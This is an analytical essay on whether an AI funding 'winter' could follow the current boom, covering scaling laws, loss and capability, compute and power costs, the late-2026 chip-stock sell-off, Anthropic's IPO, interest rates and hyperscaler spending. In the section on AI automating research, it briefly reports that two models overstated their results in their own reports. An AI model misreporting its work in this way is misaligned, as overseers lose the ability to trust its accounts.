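The evidence makes it very unlikely that people will abandon AI the way companies abandoned expert systems. ChatGPT alone has more paying subscribers than most countries have people, and business use is still rising. There is much weaker evidence that customers will keep increasing their spending as quickly as the industry's plans require. Weekly users could keep rising for a long time even if spending grew too slowly to meet those plans. Earlier warnings than a drop in weekly users would be a fall in paying subscribers, companies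 renewing their contracts for fewer employees, or businesses that capped their use in 2026 spending less in 2027.

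## Scaling: whether progress can be counted on to continue

The third premise of the no-winter argument is that AI will keep improving as developers use more computing power and data. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, because customers mostly pay for the newest models and investors are funding models that don't exist yet.

Optimists support the premise by arguing that earlier booms ended because the technology stalled. American funders gave up on machine translation in 1966, and expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. Nobody could simply buy an improvement in either case. Optimists argue that with deep learning, a company can get a better model by spending ten times as much on computing power, and can use a formula to predict roughly how much better it will be. If so, building a data centre years before anyone knows what it will be used for is less risky than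 it looks.

### The formula

The formula concerns a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and outputs a probability for each possible next token. If the probability of "chocolate" is 50 per cent, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. The loss would be 0.11 if the probability were 90 per cent. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a large amount of text that it hasn't seen before.

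Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power. For a quantity of computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, they fitted

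loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by about 21 per cent. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times as much.

These returns are poor, but the relation held steady while computing power varied by a factor of a hundred million. Later in 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and its loss was close to the formula's prediction.

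Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore adds a floor below which loss cannot fall, and advises treating the law as a local fit to the data instead of a universal theorem. The floor reduces the benefit of adding computing power. If a model's loss is 0.9 and the floor is 0.5, ten times the computing power takes 11 per cent off only the 0.4 above the floor, so total loss falls by about 5 per cent.

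Better methods can also produce better results than the formula predicts. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers following the 2020 results had been training models that were too large on too little text. A model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, performed better with the same computing power.

### Why lower loss isn't the same as usefulness

The premise also needs a link between loss and what a model can do, because customers don't pay for lower loss itself. The best evidence on this link is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of the company's own code. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) gives the main values. The middle column below converts each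 value into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40 per cent | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45 per cent | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47 per cent | One solution after another to open mathematical problems |

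Between the first row and the last, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points. Yet GPT-3.5 often got school arithmetic wrong, while the later models were producing new mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they suddenly began to solve them. A researcher with the formula could have predicted the loss of 0.76 quite well without having any idea that models would start solving open problems at that loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

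The next fall in loss could bring something enormously valuable, and Huxiu reports that Pachocki thinks another jump may come at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. It could also bring better predictions but little that anyone wants to pay for. Investors cannot tell from the formula which outcome is more likely.

Loss can even get worse without making a model less useful. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, but it could still write software or prove theorems.

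### What developers scale now

The 2020 formula describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024 the labs have put much more effort into a later stage, reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer, so developers can also get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question.

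These methods can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. That difference is roughly a generation of progress, and the scaling law of 2020 could not have predicted any of it.

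In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, fitted trends to four measures of ability to see how much difference reasoning models had made overall. On three of them, reasoning models jumped ahead of non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast. The exception was a test that gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

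The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. It can take months to find out whether a lawyer's advice or a marketing plan was good, so a developer can't easily run a million attempts and reward the best. For businesses to pay the sums the industry is counting on, AI would need to do a lot of this kind of work.

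The new methods also add a cost that grows with use. A lab trains a model once, however many people use it, but pays for the longer working on every question. This increases demand for chips, which helps chipmakers, but it also makes each answer more expensive, which may put off customers.

### Earlier claims of a wall

People have announced the end of this progress several times. Marcus and Piekniewski did so in 2018, before the scaling laws existed. They relied mostly on evidence from image recognition, and progress in language models soon made their examples out of date.

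Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips had begun to. He added that they measured how well models predicted words, not whether they understood them. Both points were fair, but he also suggested that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, a year before GPT-4 appeared. In October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chawla, Nakov and colleagues raised a different worry in *Ten Years after ImageNet*. They were impressed by the technology but thought that the failure of a flagship project, such as self-driving cars, could trigger another winter.

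The claims of late 2024 came from people with much better information. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. He said in a talk the following month that there was only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users were disappointed.

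OpenAI's loss record now largely supports these reports. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

AI has improved a great deal since the reports in 2024 that it had hit a wall. On Epoch AI's index, the best model of March 2025 scored 144.6 and the best of March 2026 scored 158.6. METR, the group that ran the experiments with programmers, also measures models by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that they can complete half the time. It originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, reports a doubling every three and a half months among recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a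 year. The 2024 reports were right that one method had slowed down at OpenAI, but within months it was clear that AI as a whole was still improving.

Even the slowdown in pretraining may have been specific to OpenAI. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Anthropic's record supports this. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish, published the company's losses in reply to Pachocki. METR found that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

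### Progress in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining has since improved very quickly. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models and found that the slope changed in February 2026. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, and afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

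People disagree about why this happened. gw thinks OpenAI was catching up by fixing its problems with pretraining, applying two years of accumulated research at once, and using computing power it had already acquired. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. The timing fits this explanation well. If gw is right, the burst will end once the backlog is used up, and progress in 2027 will fall short of the recent steep trend.

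Part of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI's older models split text into shorter tokens than GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its progress after GPT-4 would look slower than it was, and later progress faster by comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, though OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

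Oddly, broader measures of ability have not changed pace to match. METR's researchers found no break in early 2026 in Epoch's index or one of their own. According to Techkoll, they offer one possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model can score higher on tests by getting better at this while its loss hardly changes, so ability may have been improving quickly all along.

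Huxiu reports METR's estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and that researchers think help from AI is probably one of the reasons. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each lab had one speed-up in which its models' rate of improvement roughly doubled. OpenAI's came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025.

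Progress has not been slow, whichever of these explanations is right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Huxiu reports that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. In early December, Techkoll reports, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, one of the best-known open problems in geometry.

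Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. This makes a stall harder to detect. Once the best models pass nearly everything on a test, their scores stop rising whether or not the models are still improving, and a new test has no earlier scores for comparison.

### Costs, chips, electricity and data

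Critics can accept all this and still doubt that the labs can afford to continue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. Ten times as much computing would cost about $400 billion a year at today's prices, nearly four times what Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn. By the 2020 formula, it would cut a model's loss by 11 per cent. Cheaper chips will reduce the bill, but probably not by enough to make another tenfold increase easy.

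The supply of computing power is also growing more slowly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, up from about 15 months at the 2023 rate. One lab can grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips, but the labs can't all do this at once.

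Electricity is one constraint on scaling. The largest data-centre campuses built for a single lab now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A campus with ten times as many of the same chips would need ten reactors' worth, and power stations take longer to build than data centres. More efficient chips help, and a lab can spread its training over several sites.

Sutskever's point about data also still holds, because people write new text far more slowly than labs can add chips. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit by training a model on its own attempts. As with the measures of ability, this works best where a program can check the result.

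These limits would matter more if most of the progress came from computing power. Suppose a model's loss is 0.9 and the computing power used to train its successors grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the supply of chips. The 2020 formula then predicts that loss will fall by about 0.04 a year. The loss of OpenAI's models fell at about half that rate before 2026 and has fallen at about four times that rate since. The comparison is crude, because the formula came from a different kind of text and OpenAI doesn't disclose how much computing power it uses for each model. But it suggests that much of the recent improvement came from better methods.

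This is encouraging for the technology, but it weakens the claim that progress is predictable. The scaling law describes what happens when developers use the same method with more computing power, but it doesn't predict when they will find a better method. In the past six years progress has come from larger models, then from more data for each model, then from reinforcement learning and letting models work for longer, and in 2026 apparently from improved pretraining. Each method arrived before the previous one had clearly stopped producing gains. A sensible investor would give that record a lot of weight, but nobody can use it to calculate when the next method will arrive.

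Progress could also stop because the labs agree to stop it. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to propose common limits, which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is sympathetic to the aim but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep discovering better methods during such a pause, and that a company could use them all at once when it ended. An agreed pause would therefore not mean that the technology was exhausted, but a long one could still hurt funding, because the labs sell mostly new models and would have to keep paying for their data centres.

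### Whether AI can find the next method

Many people in the industry expect AI itself to supply the new methods. Pachocki expects that as soon as 2027 deep-learning research could speed up like an avalanche, as mathematics did. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. One researcher who worked on GPT-6.2's pretraining said the key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

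Epoch AI tested the idea more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to match a training method that human researchers had recently devised, by inventing one of their own without having seen the original. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

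That is one task, and models have improved since, so it is weak evidence of what they will be able to do in a year. Still, AI would have to find good training methods to make progress self-sustaining. The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder intellectual problem, but a mathematician can check each step of a proof immediately. A researcher may have to spend a lot of money on computing to learn whether a new training method works at scale.

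Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI has contributed to its own progress. In October 2026 the lab reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in how it organises its work. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

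Both accounts could be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But the October account deserves more weight for now because it rests on measurements, while the November one is an executive's remark in an interview, made amid intense competition to appear ahead.

### Long tasks

Unreliability may also limit what AI can earn. A model's time horizon describes tasks it completes only half the time, and few businesses would accept an employee who failed that often. OpenAI's agents have improved but still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks.

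Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Theo Browne, a programmer who tested GPT-6.2 before its release and asked it to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later it had stopped and needed him to choose which of two obscurely named video files one of its sub-agents should write, which he had no way of knowing.

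Optimists can take some hope from the same arithmetic. If the agent gets 99.9 per cent of steps right, it completes 90 per cent of those tasks, so a modest technical improvement could mean that people no longer have to watch it work. Such progress might raise revenue more than a mathematical breakthrough would.

### Whether better models bring more money

The premise about scaling assumes that funding will keep rising as long as ability does, though optimists rarely say so. Funding has sometimes risen with ability. Willison, who has followed programming agents closely, says they became noticeably more useful in November 2025. He later argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had found "product-market fit", meaning a product that many people want enough to pay for, and cited stories of companies surprised by the size of their AI bills. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then more than tripled between the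 first and third quarters of 2026.

GPT-6.2 is a counterexample. By OpenAI's measure, it was a huge advance on GPT-5.2, released less than a year earlier. Yet its poor reception reportedly helped stall OpenAI's revenue. Willison noted in November that it scored slightly below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various tests and that some users found its way of communicating confusing. Customers were comparing it with competing models and didn't care much how far it had improved on GPT-5.2.

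Models can also become more capable than customers need. A model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may be worth no more than its predecessor to a company that wants to summarise complaints. The company might stay with the older model, especially since the price of any given level of ability falls so quickly. Other customers will want the extra ability, perhaps to design drugs or run whole software projects, but they may need years to reorganise their work around it. Most businesses have yet to report large gains from the models they already have.

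Better methods can even reduce the need for investment. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, a lab can either train a much better model with the chips it has or buy fewer chips. So far the labs have chosen better models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it had apparently trained very cheaply, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that demand for its chips would fall. But the hyperscalers spent more on data centres that year than the year before. Money was plentiful then, though, and a lab that had trouble raising it might buy fewer chips instead.

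The scaling evidence therefore bears mainly on one kind of winter, in which AI stops improving and investors give up on it. As of late 2026, such a winter looks very unlikely to begin soon. OpenAI's record includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so at least one more advance has already happened. Two separate methods, pretraining and reinforcement learning, are also still producing gains. A stall several years from now is harder to rule out, because by then progress will depend on methods nobody has found and on tenfold increases in computing power that may be too expensive.

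The evidence on scaling doesn't cover other causes of a winter, because a scaling law only relates a model's loss to the computing power used to train it. It assumes that someone has paid for the computing power, and it leaves out interest rates, lenders' confidence and customers' budgets. AI share prices fell in the same month that the Riemann hypothesis was settled. If funding did dry up, the labs could keep looking for better methods on the chips they already own, as researchers kept working through the 1990s, so AI could keep improving for years afterwards.

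## How a market fall could become a winter, or stop short of one

The fourth premise of the no-winter argument is that AI's funders won't withdraw, because they are too rich, too numerous or too afraid of their rivals. The funders had good reason to reconsider in the autumn of 2026. In about two months, an index of leading chipmakers lost a quarter of its value, and some companies that rent out computing power lost half of theirs.

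Falling share prices could start a winter by making it more expensive for AI companies to raise more money, though they don't directly reduce research budgets. Companies might then build fewer data centres, start-ups that depend on investors' money might fail, labs might cut their research, and staff might leave the field. This would probably take years, and at each step something might stop the decline from spreading.

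### The sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite share index set a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it fell 5.5 per cent, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the Democrats' sweeping victory in the midterm elections, which made investors expect more opposition to new data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States was due to add in 2028.

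In mid-November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. On 20 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.28 per cent, wiping out its gains since January, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

Chip shares fell furthest. The figures below come from Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

| Shares | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
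| PHLX chip index | October 2026 | −15.4 per cent |
| PHLX chip index | November 2026 | −11.7 per cent |
| PHLX chip index | Both months together | −25.3 per cent |
| PHLX chip index | 22 June (its record) to 30 November | −35.5 per cent |
| PHLX chip index | Start of 2026 to 30 November | +33.3 per cent |
| Nvidia | November 2026 | −25.5 per cent |
| Broadcom | November 2026 | −0.6 per cent |

The index fell by more than 10 per cent in two consecutive months for the first time since 2008, but anyone who had bought in January still had a large gain. It has stayed volatile. According to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026), it passed 10,000 again in early December and lost 6.4 per cent the next day.

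Gary Marcus (2026) thought this was the end of the bubble. In *Game over, man?*, published on 16 November, he noted that Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61 per cent since September 2025, when he had called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". He argued that Nvidia had acted as the industry's bank by investing in its own customers, and that it would now stop doing so. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, was expected to rein in such deals. Marcus also repeated his older argument that AI labs have no lasting technical advantage, so they struggle to make profits and can't keep buying chips indefinitely.

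Part of this soon became outdated. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, so the company may well keep financing its customers. But Marcus was right about Oracle, and his argument about profits doesn't depend on who runs Nvidia.

David Cahn, the investor who calculated how much revenue the industry's chips need to earn, read the same events differently. He wrote on 30 November that share prices had fallen while AI was improving faster than ever. He thinks people had confused AI with the boom in capital spending, and that only the boom had become unsustainable. The autumn's events fit this reading, since investors were reacting to interest rates, an election and a resignation, none of which showed that the technology had failed.

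But a technology can improve while its funding collapses, and Cahn wrote that "the public market carnage is probably just the beginning". He and Marcus disagree much more about the technology than about its funding.

### Dearer capital

A company that already has all the money it needs can ignore a fall in its share price for a while, but one that needs more must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. If a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, the buyers end up with about 9 per cent of it. If its value halves before the sale, they get about 17 per cent. Lenders also become warier, because a lower share price often means that investors expect the company to have less profit with which to repay its loans.

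CoreWeave, the largest of the neo-clouds, was among the first companies affected. It owes about $50 billion and is losing money, according to Preda (2026), in *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*. Its shares lost at least half their value in the month to 5 November. The Straits Times reports that the price of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record that day, about 12.7 per cent of the insured sum per year.

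That price implies a high risk of default. If lenders would lose 60 cents of each dollar in a default, a seller of the insurance breaks even when the chance of default is 12.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, CoreWeave would have about a one in three chance of going five years without defaulting. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking on the risk. Insurance against an Intel default also reached a record price that day, but it cost only 1.5 per cent a year.

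Ma (2026) reports in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that CoreWeave's chief executive told employees its orders were more than enough to support its debts. Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist whom Ma quotes, doubts that CoreWeave's troubles reveal much about the rest of the industry. He says investors have treated one weak company after another as a warning, and the market has gone on to new highs each time. But he expects lenders to question the most speculative projects as interest rates rise, and says he doesn't know how much further rates can rise before they cause serious trouble.

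Investors can tell companies apart, which limits the damage here. In November Nvidia lost a quarter of its value while Broadcom, which also sells AI chips, lost almost nothing. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan, quoted in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026), says markets have started to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, pulled back from a planned share sale in October. If investors refuse money to companies like Firmus and give it to stronger ones, total funding needn't fall.

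### Anthropic's share sale

The best evidence that investors were still willing to fund AI was Anthropic's IPO on 19 November, between the two big falls. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

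Nearly all of the money raised in Anthropic's IPO was new money for AI, because it went to the company rather than to early investors selling their shares. *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the company sold about 956 million shares. It therefore received about $79 billion before fees, more than its computing and infrastructure bills for the coming year.

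Marcus had written three days earlier that Anthropic's finances didn't justify the valuation it hoped for, and that selling such speculative shares in a crash "won't be easy". The price was higher than expected. The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but Forlini reports that they were about 45 per cent above that by 4 December.

The sale shows that a very large company with fast-growing revenue could raise money in a bad month. It shows much less about companies with weaker finances, where a funding shortage would begin. Anthropic was also a little lucky with its timing, since the Nasdaq fell more than 5 per cent the next day.

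### Interest rates

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, expects rising interest rates to end the boom. He made the argument in an October 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) translates. He accepts that AI is one of the most transformative technologies in a century, but thinks real promise produces the largest bubbles.

The US government must keep borrowing heavily because its deficit exceeds 6 per cent of the country's annual output. AI companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits, but they increasingly borrow as well. In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي لن تصمد أمام ارتفاع أسعار الفائدة*, Sharma (2026) expects AI-related borrowing to exceed $600 billion in 2026, ten times as much as in 2024. He argues that governments and AI companies are competing for the same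 lenders, who can demand higher interest from both.

Sharma expects the weakest borrowers to fail first and the trouble to spread from there, as it did from American mortgages in 2008. He thinks a few tens of billions of dollars of debt could bring down the whole AI system. Optimists reply that a few percentage points of interest hardly matter to companies that expect enormous gains.

On cost alone, the optimists have a point. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal amounts over the five years they last. At 5 per cent interest it pays $2.31 billion a year. At 8 per cent it pays $2.50 billion, only 8 per cent more, because most of each payment goes towards the chips. The same rise in interest has a larger effect on a building that the company pays for over 30 years, increasing the yearly payment on $10 billion from $0.65 billion to $0.89 billion, or by 37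 per cent.

Rates affect weak borrowers much more. If lenders add 12.7 percentage points to a basic rate of 5 per cent, as the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt suggests they might, the yearly payment for five years of chips rises to about $3.2 billion, nearly 40 per cent more than at 5 per cent. Some lenders would refuse to lend at any interest rate. Sharma's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about nervous lenders than as one about the cost of interest. This is also a reason to doubt precise thresholds, such as the one in *When do bond yields become too high?* (Labia, 2026), which suggests that projects could halt if the interest rate on ten-year US government debt rose decisively above 5 per cent.

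Sharma also says that every great boom of the past three centuries ended while credit was tightening. Judging how dangerous tightening is would also require counting the booms that survived it. The AI boom is one example. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and private investment in AI fell but then more than tripled.

A fall in AI borrowing could also ease some of the pressure on interest rates. In August the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* described AI financing as large enough to push up the interest that the US government pays. If so, a pause in building data centres would leave more money for other borrowers and bring rates down a little. Ma instead blames the Iran war and oil prices for the rise in rates. If that is right, a pause would lower rates less.

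The shock could also reach AI's customers through the wider economy. By Sharma's count, ten companies leading in AI make up nearly 40 per cent of the S&P 500, in which many Americans hold their savings. The index lost 4.4 per cent on 5 November, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). People who feel poorer spend less, and businesses that sell less have smaller budgets for AI. The International Monetary Fund warned in October that the world economy was vulnerable to a fall in AI shares, as Landymore (2026) reports in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*.

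None of this would happen quickly. Sharma points out that technology shares first fell sharply in early 2000, but investors were still rushing into technology funds late that year and lost their enthusiasm only in 2001. On that timetable, December 2026 was far too early to conclude that the industry had escaped a winter.

### Whether the largest companies would cut

Most of the money for data centres comes from a few very large companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reports plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, 80 per cent more than in 2025. *Big tech spends more than $1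 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) had put the total at $745 billion in July, so it hardly changed as markets grew more nervous.

These companies can absorb large losses because they have profits from other businesses. A fall in CoreWeave's shares doesn't stop people from searching on Google or shopping on Amazon. But free cash flow has turned negative at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still fund most of its spending without lenders. Suppose its ordinary business generates $180 billion in cash a year and it spends $205 billion on data centres, so its free cash flow is −$25 billion. If it had no savings and nobody would lend to it, it would have to cut data-centre spending by $25 billion, or 12 per cent. That would hurt its suppliers, who expect rapid growth, but it would be far less severe than the end of the expert-systems boom.

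Shareholders may threaten this spending more than lenders do. Managers who could still afford to build might stop because shareholders no longer believed the data centres would make money. Fear of falling behind rivals would be less likely to keep them building if one large company cut back and its share price rose.

By early December there was little sign of such cuts. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts in late October that the company expected to keep investing heavily. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-centre projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three of its smaller suppliers. That could be ordinary caution or an early step towards ordering less. The hyperscalers' plans for 2027 will be much better evidence, because the companies will have made them after the sell-off.

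### Three trillion dollars of promises

The largest companies have also signed contracts that make it hard to stop spending. Bloomberg found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that haven't started yet, some of which run for 30 years.

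Spending commitments were growing quickly until the sell-off. In July, Wallstreetcn's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* put Alphabet's at $902 billion and Meta's at nearly $700 billion, each up roughly $100 billion in about three months.

Not all of this money is for AI, since the total includes consumer gadgets at Meta and payments for films, music or other content at Alphabet and Amazon. It leaves out the companies' existing leases and debts. Alphabet has promised about five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, but some payments are decades away, so this doesn't guarantee five more years of building at the present rate.

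Contracts like these limit how fast spending can fall. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on AI and has already committed to spending $60 billion next year. Even if its managers become pessimistic, they can cut next year's spending by at most 40 per cent without breaking a contract. Its suppliers can use the promised income to pay their own staff and lenders. Within a year or two, the managers may be optimistic again.

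The same contracts become dangerous if the company runs short of money. If it can find only $40 billion, it must borrow the other $20 billion when lenders are least willing, or break its contracts and pass the loss on to its suppliers. It would also cut everything it hadn't committed to buy. New research projects and hiring are easier to cancel than a 30-year lease, so long-term commitments could protect data centres at the expense of research.

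How much signed leases would slow a downturn also depends on the developers who supply the data centres. A developer usually has to borrow to build a data centre before the tenant starts paying rent. If lenders turn the developer down, it may never finish the building, and the tenant may never owe the rent. Some of the leases Meta has signed could therefore end without Meta breaking them.

Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world and can probably keep their promises even in a bad recession. Oracle is in a weaker position. It was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centres, and it doesn't expect the figure to be positive again until 2028. Until then it plans to reduce its upfront costs through credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. This makes Oracle less dependent on banks, but more dependent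 on other AI companies that might run short of money at the same time.

### Start-ups that can't cut their costs

A shortage of money would hit start-ups sooner. In the downturn that began in 2022, many software start-ups survived by laying off staff until their revenue covered their costs. Cahn argues that most AI start-ups can't do this because they have few employees and spend almost all their money on chips.

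Suppose two start-ups each have revenue of $50 million a year and costs of $70 million. The software company spends $60 million on staff and $10 million on computers. If it dismisses a third of its staff, it breaks even. The AI company spends $10 million on staff and $60 million on computing, so it would still lose $10 million even if it dismissed everyone. Cahn expects AI companies like this one to go bankrupt or raise money in "down rounds", in which they sell shares for less than earlier investors paid.

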